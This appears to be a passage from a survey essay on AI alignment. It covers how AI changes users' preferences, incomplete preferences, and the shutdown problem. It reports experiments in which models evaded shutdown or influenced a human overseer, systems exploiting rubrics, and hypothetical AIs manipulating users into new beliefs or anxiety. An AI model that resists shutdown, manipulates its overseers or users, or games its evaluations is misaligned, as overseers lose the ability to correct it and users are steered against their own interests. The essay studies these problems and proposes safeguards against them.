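1. V_θ(π) ≥ V_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ.
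2. No other policy that meets the first condition is at least as good by every θ and better by at least one.

They illustrate this with Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. The numbers here are invented to fit their description:

| Judged by Taylor as | Stay stuck | Cook | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0 | 5 | 5 |
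| A cook | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| A teacher | 0 | 3 | 10 |

Neither career is best in every row, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But both careers rank above staying stuck in every row, so ParetoUD permits the AI to encourage either. Multiplying a row by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change this result, because the method never compares one row with another. Averages and maximin lack this advantage. However, ParetoUD doesn't determine which career to encourage.

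A policy is ruled out if it scores below inaction under even one θ. Bob's original preferences give inaction the highest possible score at every step, so any policy that ever shows him a conspiracy theory scores lower under them, which leaves only inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a designer in this position should ask whether to build the system at all.

The rule is stricter than it may appear because the list of reachable preferences includes every θ that some policy could produce, even if the AI would never follow that policy. Suppose an AI tutor is persuasive enough to turn a pupil against mathematics. The preferences the pupil would then have count, and they may rule out the lessons. A more persuasive AI can produce a wider range of preferences, so it may have fewer permitted actions.

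A unanimity requirement can also permit dubious influence. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always falls one short of his target. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Under his original preferences, this scores 0 instead of −1. Under his anxious preferences, it scores −5, but inaction would score even lower because he would be just as anxious and further from his target. ParetoUD therefore permits the AI to frighten him. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

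### Choosing for changing selves

Philosophers discussed choices of this kind long before they came up in AI. Parfit considered whether a person could evaluate her life as a whole, from no particular time, and concluded that in practice she cannot, because she always makes the evaluation at some time. He also examined the present-aim theory, which holds that rational action serves one's present aims and gives future aims no special weight. Carroll and colleagues regard initial reward as the rough counterpart of this theory. L. A. Paul argues that people have no rational basis for choosing whether to have experiences that transform their values.

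Richard Pettigrew is more optimistic. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes maximising a weighted average of the utilities of one's past, present and future selves. In Bob's case, let w be the weight on his original preferences and 1 − w the weight on the altered ones. Showing conspiracy theories is worth 100 − 200w per step, and doing nothing is worth 110w − 100. With equal weights, these values are 0 and −45, so by this method the AI should convert him. Doing nothing scores higher only if w exceeds about 0.65. The method gives a definite answer once somebody has set the weights and put both selves' utilities on one scale. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who reassesses the weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans.

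A related debate concerns nudges, which are small changes in how institutions present choices. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off afterwards as judged by themselves. Bob's conversion would pass this test, since the altered Bob approves of it. Pettigrew requires people to approve both before and after the nudge. Bob's conversion fails this stricter test because the original Bob would not have approved. The first condition of ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions and to every reachable θ.

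There may be no rule that works from the rewards alone. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energetic, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Bob's case has exactly the same numbers, so no formula that takes only the rewards and transition probabilities as input can have the AI nudge Diana but not convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle that this description may leave out something relevant, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are false, but they doubt that designers could record everything relevant in practice.

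### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid having to say which preferences are right. They call part of the world's state "delicate" if what we want for it is hard to specify and it is easy to manipulate with bad results, as a person's political beliefs might be. They aim to leave the agent with no incentive to control such parts.

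A headline can get clicks directly, because it interests the reader, or indirectly, by making her angrier so that she clicks more in future. A path-specific objective counts only the reward from the direct effect. Much like the natural-shift objective, it scores actions as if the delicate state, here the reader's anger, had followed its natural course.

The reader may still become angrier as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need an assumption, which they call stability, that an agent with no systematic incentive to influence the delicate state is safe even if its actions do affect that state. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings are stable, and say the simulated recommender in Farquhar and colleagues' article is not. An AI that picked posts at random would have no incentive to change anybody, but people would still change as they read the posts, so Carroll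 and colleagues count side effects as influence too.

### Evidence that AI changes people

Several experiments show that AI can shift what people think. In a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), cited by Tomašev and colleagues, writing with an opinionated language model moved people's views on policy. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when it had basic information about its opponents. In a study by Costello and colleagues (2024), short conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

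*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes older experiments on social media. In one, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people, which shifted the emotions they expressed in their own posts. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

These studies measured opinions, beliefs and emotions, which are only part of what θ covers. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers deliberately set up the influence. The results show that AI can change people, but not that training for satisfaction or engagement leads it to do so unprompted. Carroll and colleagues say it is an open question whether recommenders trained by reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term strategies. They see clickbait and flattery by chatbots as documented cases that fit their analysis.

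### When influence is the purpose

Carroll and colleagues point out that influencing users may be the main benefit of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. In one of their examples, a chatbot learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it keeps maximising those initial preferences, it will encourage these patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. A strict ban on influencing users would prevent this harm, but it would also prevent the chatbot from providing therapy.

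Kanwal and Tran go further and argue that influence is unavoidable. People often come to value an option more after choosing it, particularly if their initial preference was weak. The wording of a question affects the answer, so even asking about people's preferences helps to form them. Any design makes some actions easier than others. Societies also shape preferences deliberately. Schools teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive.

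This argument against a ban is persuasive, but it doesn't show that an AI should decide which changes are improvements. A patient who enters therapy has usually asked to change. Carroll and colleagues note that their formalism cannot directly express this wish to change, because each R_θ evaluates the AI's actions, not the change from one θ to another.

### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose to estimate a person's well-being and maximise it within limits on how the AI may change her. They suggest five:

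- Her short-term wants, goals, identity and values should not come into lasting conflict.
- She should endorse the whole course of events when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences should stay close to where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- Factual errors that shape her preferences should not grow.
- The less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

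The third limit is the most concrete. Let Δ(t) be the distance between her average preferences at time t under the AI's policy and under the baseline. The policy must satisfy

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t,

where B is a total budget for influence and δ a cap.

Suppose that under the baseline a reader would always want 20% of her news to be about politics. If the AI raises this to 25% for 100 days, it uses 500 points of its budget. Raising it to 60% for two days uses only 80 points, though a cap below 40 points would forbid it. Small, lasting changes, the kind a good teacher produces, therefore use a lot of the budget. As written, the cap limits distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. The formula also misses some influence because it compares averages. If the AI is equally likely to push her to 0% or to 40%,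 the average stays at 20% and Δ is zero. Comparing whole distributions would catch this.

With a suitable baseline, an AI tutor's influence on a student's preferences can count as acceptable. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the AI tutor with a human tutor instead of with no tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate if the person is already on a harmful course, such as addiction.

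The limits have to work together. The second judges events by the person's preferences at the end, so it would allow the change to Bob, as the final-reward objective would. The limit on factual errors might protect him. Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often, and their scheme permits more action. But it leaves much more for designers to decide, including the budget, the cap, the baseline and every measure of distance. They have not yet tested it.

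Tomašev and colleagues study influence that involves no maximising at all. In their model, an assistant gradually pulls its user towards its own picture of her values, which is always slightly out of date. Suppose the values that suit her surroundings move at a constant speed v. At each step, she closes a fraction w of the gap between her values and these, and the assistant's picture closes a fraction λ of the gap between itself and her. The assistant pulls her back by a fraction α of that second gap. Once everything moves at speed v, the picture trails her by v/λ, and she trails her surroundings by

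v · (1 + α/λ) / w.

With the default values v = 0.002, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, her lag is 0.04 without the pull, 0.08 with α = 0.1 and 0.24 with α = 0.5. The gap between her and the assistant is 0.02 in every case, so the assistant seems to understand her equally well however much it increases her lag. The pull is an assumption of the model, and its strength in real assistants is unknown.

Updating the picture faster reduces the lag. With α = 0.5, raising λ to 0.5 cuts it from 0.24 to 0.08. Tomašev and colleagues also propose weakening the pull whenever the user falls behind, and in their simulations this lets her adapt after a sudden shock. But the rule uses the distance between her values and those that suit her surroundings, so the assistant would need its own view of which values she ought to have.

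## Can an agent act well without a complete ranking of outcomes?

ParetoUD can approve two careers for Taylor without ranking one above the other or treating them as equally good. A maximiser can't do this, because a reward function gives every option a number, so any two options are either ranked or tied. Preferences that leave some pairs of options neither ranked nor tied are called incomplete.

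### Unranked options are not equal options

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes an ice cream shop customer who has no preference between pistachio and mint. If she were indifferent, the slightest improvement to the mint would make her prefer it to pistachio. But when the shop adds chocolate chips, she likes the mint better than before and still has no preference between it and pistachio. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No single reward function can represent it, because pistachio would need the same reward as both plain mint and mint with chips, but mint with chips must have a higher reward than plain mint.

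Thornley defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random. A random choice can mean either indifference or a preferential gap. If one option is slightly improved, an indifferent agent will always choose it, while an agent with a preferential gap may still choose at random.

A set of reward functions can represent such gaps. One option is better than another only if every function in the set agrees. Suppose the customer cares about richness and freshness:

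| Flavour | Richness | Freshness |
|---|---|---|
| Pistachio | 8 | 3 |
| Mint | 4 | 6 |
| Mint with chocolate chips | 5 | 7 |
| Mint with raisins | 2 | 2 |

Mint with chips beats plain mint on both counts. Pistachio is unranked against either of them, but it beats mint with raisins.

The functions in the set might be one person's different values, several people's wishes, or competing hypotheses about a single true reward. Benavoli and colleagues show that a machine can learn such a set if people may select more than one option. From 100 simulated choices among 60 options, their method recovered two hidden functions, except for changes of scale that don't affect the choices.

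### What to do when options are unranked

In the earlier example, option A was worth 12 under reward function R1 and −8 under R2, option B was worth 4 and 1, and doing nothing was worth 0 under both. B therefore ranks above doing nothing, but A is unranked against both alternatives because R1 and R2 disagree about it.

One rule is to choose any option that no other option beats. It permits A and B, and an agent could pick between them at random. The rule is easy to apply but offers little protection, since it allows A despite the loss of 8 under R2. Benavoli and colleagues also describe a stricter version that permits only options that rank first under at least one function. This version still allows A, and it would exclude a compromise worth 8 under R1 and 0 under R2.

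A more cautious agent keeps the status quo unless another option beats it. If it is doing nothing, it will switch to B but never to A. If it has already started on A, it will continue with A, because B does not beat A under R1. Thornley adds that some choices have no obvious status quo.

The agent could also ask, but the ice cream customer may have no answer to give.

### Can someone trade the agent into a worse position?

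Critics argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can end up worse off by its own standards. Suppose the customer is holding mint with chocolate chips. The seller offers to swap it for pistachio, then offers to swap the pistachio for plain mint, and she has no reason to refuse either offer. If she accepts both, she ends up with plain mint, which she likes less than what she started with. If she tosses a coin over each offer, this will happen a quarter of the time.

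Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Circular preferences make a person want every trade in the series, whereas incomplete preferences only permit each one. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an article from a 2023 research programme on AI alignment, uses this difference to prove that preferences without circles never force an agent into a loss when the agent knows what each choice leads to, even if it never looks ahead.

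The agent might still accept losses by chance. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that incomplete preferences lead agents to follow plans that are worse than others they could have followed. The article responds with an extra rule for breaking ties, under which the agent rejects any otherwise acceptable plan that is worse than an option it gave up earlier. Having given up the mint with chips, the customer refuses plain mint. The rule never makes her act against her preferences, since she did not prefer plain mint to pistachio. The article proves that an agent following this rule avoids such losses, and extends the result to uncertain outcomes.

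Thornley replies similarly that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because they think a preference between two options should not depend on past events. Thornley answers that a machine's designer need only care whether the machine can do it.

Another worry is that the rule gradually fills the gaps in the agent's ranking. After the first swap, the customer always refuses plain mint, just as she would if she preferred pistachio. The article compares this to a mule that cannot rank hay and water. Once the mule is walking towards the water, its destination is predictable, but its initial choice was still arbitrary. If the agent later meets options it had not foreseen, some gaps may close in practice, but the article proves a limit on how many.

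The money-pump argument therefore works against an agent that considers each trade in isolation, but not against one that plans ahead or remembers what it has turned down. If the agent relies on memory, copies of it that share a budget must also share their records. Otherwise, each copy could accept one of the swaps, leaving them worse off overall.

### Forced choices and absolute priorities

Benavoli and colleagues argue that safe AI requires uncertainty about what people want, incomplete preferences, and absolute priority for some instructions. They extend the off-switch game to argue for uncertainty. Their argument for incompleteness concerns gaps in the human's preferences, which the robot has to learn about.

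Suppose an employee decides on refunds and cares about both the company's cash and its returns policy. Standard preference data would force her to choose between options that she cannot rank. To do so, she gives each value a weight of about one half, but the weight varies between occasions with a standard deviation of τ. If option x is better than option y by d₁ on one value and by d₂ on the other, she picks x with a probability of about

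Φ((d₁ + d₂) / (2τ · |d₁ − d₂|)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Let τ be 0.1. If d₁ is 0.6 and d₂ is 0.4, she picks x practically every time. If d₁ is 3 and d₂ is −2, the average advantage of x is the same, but she picks it only 84% of the time. She has made no mistakes, yet a model with a single reward function would treat the other 16% of her choices as noise.

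In one model, a robot that is certain of its estimate never defers to a person whose choices look noisy. A person forced to choose between options she does not rank can therefore lose control of the robot. If she can instead say that the options are unranked, deferring to her is never worse than the robot's other actions, provided she is rational.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single reward function, under which an uncertain robot's best action was to defer to a rational person. With incomplete preferences, deferring may be only one of several actions that the robot cannot rank against each other. Benavoli and colleagues have the robot take no action in such cases, so its caution comes partly from this rule and not only from the incompleteness.

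The argument for absolute priorities uses the example of a robot that should obey shutdown commands. Its designer could add a bonus to the value of every action that obeys the command. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10, disobeying has a higher value whenever it would let the robot finish more than ten extra tasks. If the number of tasks has no limit, no finite bonus is large enough to ensure obedience. An infinite bonus would make all obedient actions equally valuable, so the robot could no longer rank good work above bad.

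Lexicographic utilities solve this by comparing options the way a dictionary orders words. The robot first compares them on obedience, and considers the value of its tasks only if they tie. Such preferences are "non-Archimedean", which means that no number of gains in task value can add up to a gain in obedience.

Absolute priorities are hard to apply when actions carry risk. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to fetch coffee by car. They consider a shutdown command easier to handle because its meaning is clear and people can prepare for its effects. But a similar problem arises if the robot can affect its future ability to obey. If even a tiny increase in the chance of obeying outranks all other work, the robot should keep checking its off switch instead of doing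 that work.

Their analysis leaves out time, as they acknowledge, so it doesn't cover a robot that acts now to prevent a later command. Their claim that safety requires lexicographic utilities is also too strong for a robot with a limited number of tasks, since they prove that a large enough finite bonus works in that case.

### An agent with no preference about when it is shut down

Thornley proposes leaving gaps in the agent's own preferences. An agent with a complete ranking will usually prefer either a later or an earlier shutdown, which gives it a reason to resist or seek shutdown. An exactly indifferent agent would have no such reason, but any small improvement to the outcome with the later shutdown would make the agent prefer that outcome. An agent with a preferential gap between the two outcomes can still have no preference after such an improvement.

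Thornley therefore proposes to train agents that have preferences only between lives of the same length, where a life is everything the agent does before shutdown. Unlike the ice cream customer's gap, which closes if the shop adds raisins to the mint, these agents' gaps between lives of different lengths never close, however much better or worse one of the lives becomes.

Such an agent chooses at random between lives of different lengths, so one might expect it to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that in the real world, no action completely rules out any length. The agent is always choosing between gambles over the same possible lengths. In his example, an agent cares only about making paperclips, and people want to shut it down:

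| Action | Total if shut down after step 1 | Total if shut down after step 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

A maximiser would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip in both cases, so it always allows shutdown. The proof assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. Similarly, someone with no favourite ice cream flavour wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a prize wheel that picks the flavour.

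If neither action is better for every length of time the agent might run, the agent adds up each action's values across those lengths and ignores how likely each length is. For example, one investment yields $1 whether the agent runs for one step or two, and another yields nothing after one step but $3 after two. If both lengths count equally, the agent chooses the second investment because its total is $3 rather than $2. Thornley takes this as evidence that his agents can make long-term investments. But the agent would make the same choice even if it were almost certain to be shut down after one step, which would usually leave the user with nothing.

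Thornley admits some exceptions. An agent might build a factory on top of its off switch by accident, or create other agents that resist shutdown. It might also expect to make more paperclips if it resists shutdown and survives, because surviving would show how powerful it is. Thornley argues that it would then make only a token effort to resist, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, that effort raises the chance of surviving the first step from 10% to 10.01%.

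Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, test a way of training such agents. The agent collects coins in a small grid, where it can press a button to delay shutdown. It plays each grid 32 times without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, the training multiplies its reward by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k),

where a is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant below 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. In the fifth round, the multiplier is 0.81 if the agent chose the same length in all four earlier rounds, and 1.23 if it never did. Because the agent cannot remember its choices, its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as possible.

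On new grids, the agents collected on average about 74% of the coin value available for the length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for agents with ordinary training. A language model with 3 billion parameters faced the same kind of choice in a multiple-choice format. In 1,000 tests, it chose the short length 564 times and the long length 436, and always took the best coin available.

Cullen and colleagues also gave the language model a chance to gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer. Models with ordinary training did so 91% of the time, compared with 47% for models with the new training. Because 47% is close to the 50% expected from random choice, the models may have learned to choose at random without learning to leave the overseer alone.

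In a revised test, two models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. The training lowered the average probability that they would do so from 62% to 30% for one model and from 42% to 23% for the other. After training, influencing shutdown was almost never the most likely answer, but in theory its probability should have been zero.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this approach can sacrifice any amount of performance. In the coin game, the agent chooses the short life half the time, even if the long one would bring a thousand times as many coins. Thornley's argument about gambles suggests that an agent in the real world would not choose at random. It would still refuse to give up anything to keep itself running, even if the user would gladly make that trade. Thornley argues that the agent is not reasoning badly, because it doesn't prefer the longer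 life. But the user may prefer it, so Thorstad's objection about lost performance still holds.

Thorstad also wants better evidence that shutdown is a serious enough problem to justify this drawback. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which thirteen models, now outdated, were solving mathematics problems when they were warned that requesting the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models evaded shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply.

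Thorstad points out that the experiment involved a single harmless task. He compares a well-trained agent to a dog that wants to eat something it has found but drops it when told to. An agent that gives some weight to human wishes might likewise stop when people urgently ask it to. Thornley intends his method as a safeguard in case training fails to produce such an agent, so the method's value depends on how likely that failure is.

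### Norms in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a more radical proposal, that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles instead of a ranking of outcomes. It argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, which such a ranking leaves out. A narrow tool would follow standards for its task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. A pupil might prefer that an AI tutor write her essay, but the norms of tutoring would forbid it. The paper also argues that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its norms. It presents these ideas as a research agenda, not a decisive argument.

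Training a system to follow norms brings back the problem of noise. Somebody has to judge whether each response meets the standard, and a model that learns these judgements produces another estimate that the system can learn to exploit. Rubrics are also written standards, and systems learned to exploit them in the experiments described earlier. Norms may still make the judgements clearer, because whether an answer is accurate is a more precise question than which of two answers somebody prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current methods for confusing judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences.

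People who want different things can sometimes agree on a norm. The ten people whose majority preferences formed a cycle might all accept an assistant that explained each of the three answers. But negotiating a norm requires rules about who takes part and what happens if they disagree, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people often contest such standards. Norms can also conflict within one role, as when an honest answer would be unkind. The designer then has to weigh them, give one absolute priority, or leave the case open.

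The norms of a role probably change more slowly than one person's tastes, but they do change, and a widely used AI could help to change them. Norms are useful because they contain information missing from people's rewards. Diana's and Bob's cases have identical rewards, but a norm can distinguish them because encouraging a reluctant client to exercise is part of a personal trainer's job, while spreading conspiracy theories is not part of a news service's. This works because people already largely agree on what trainers and news services are for. People would first have to reach such an agreement about a new kind of AI companion or adviser, possibly while the system was already influencing their views.
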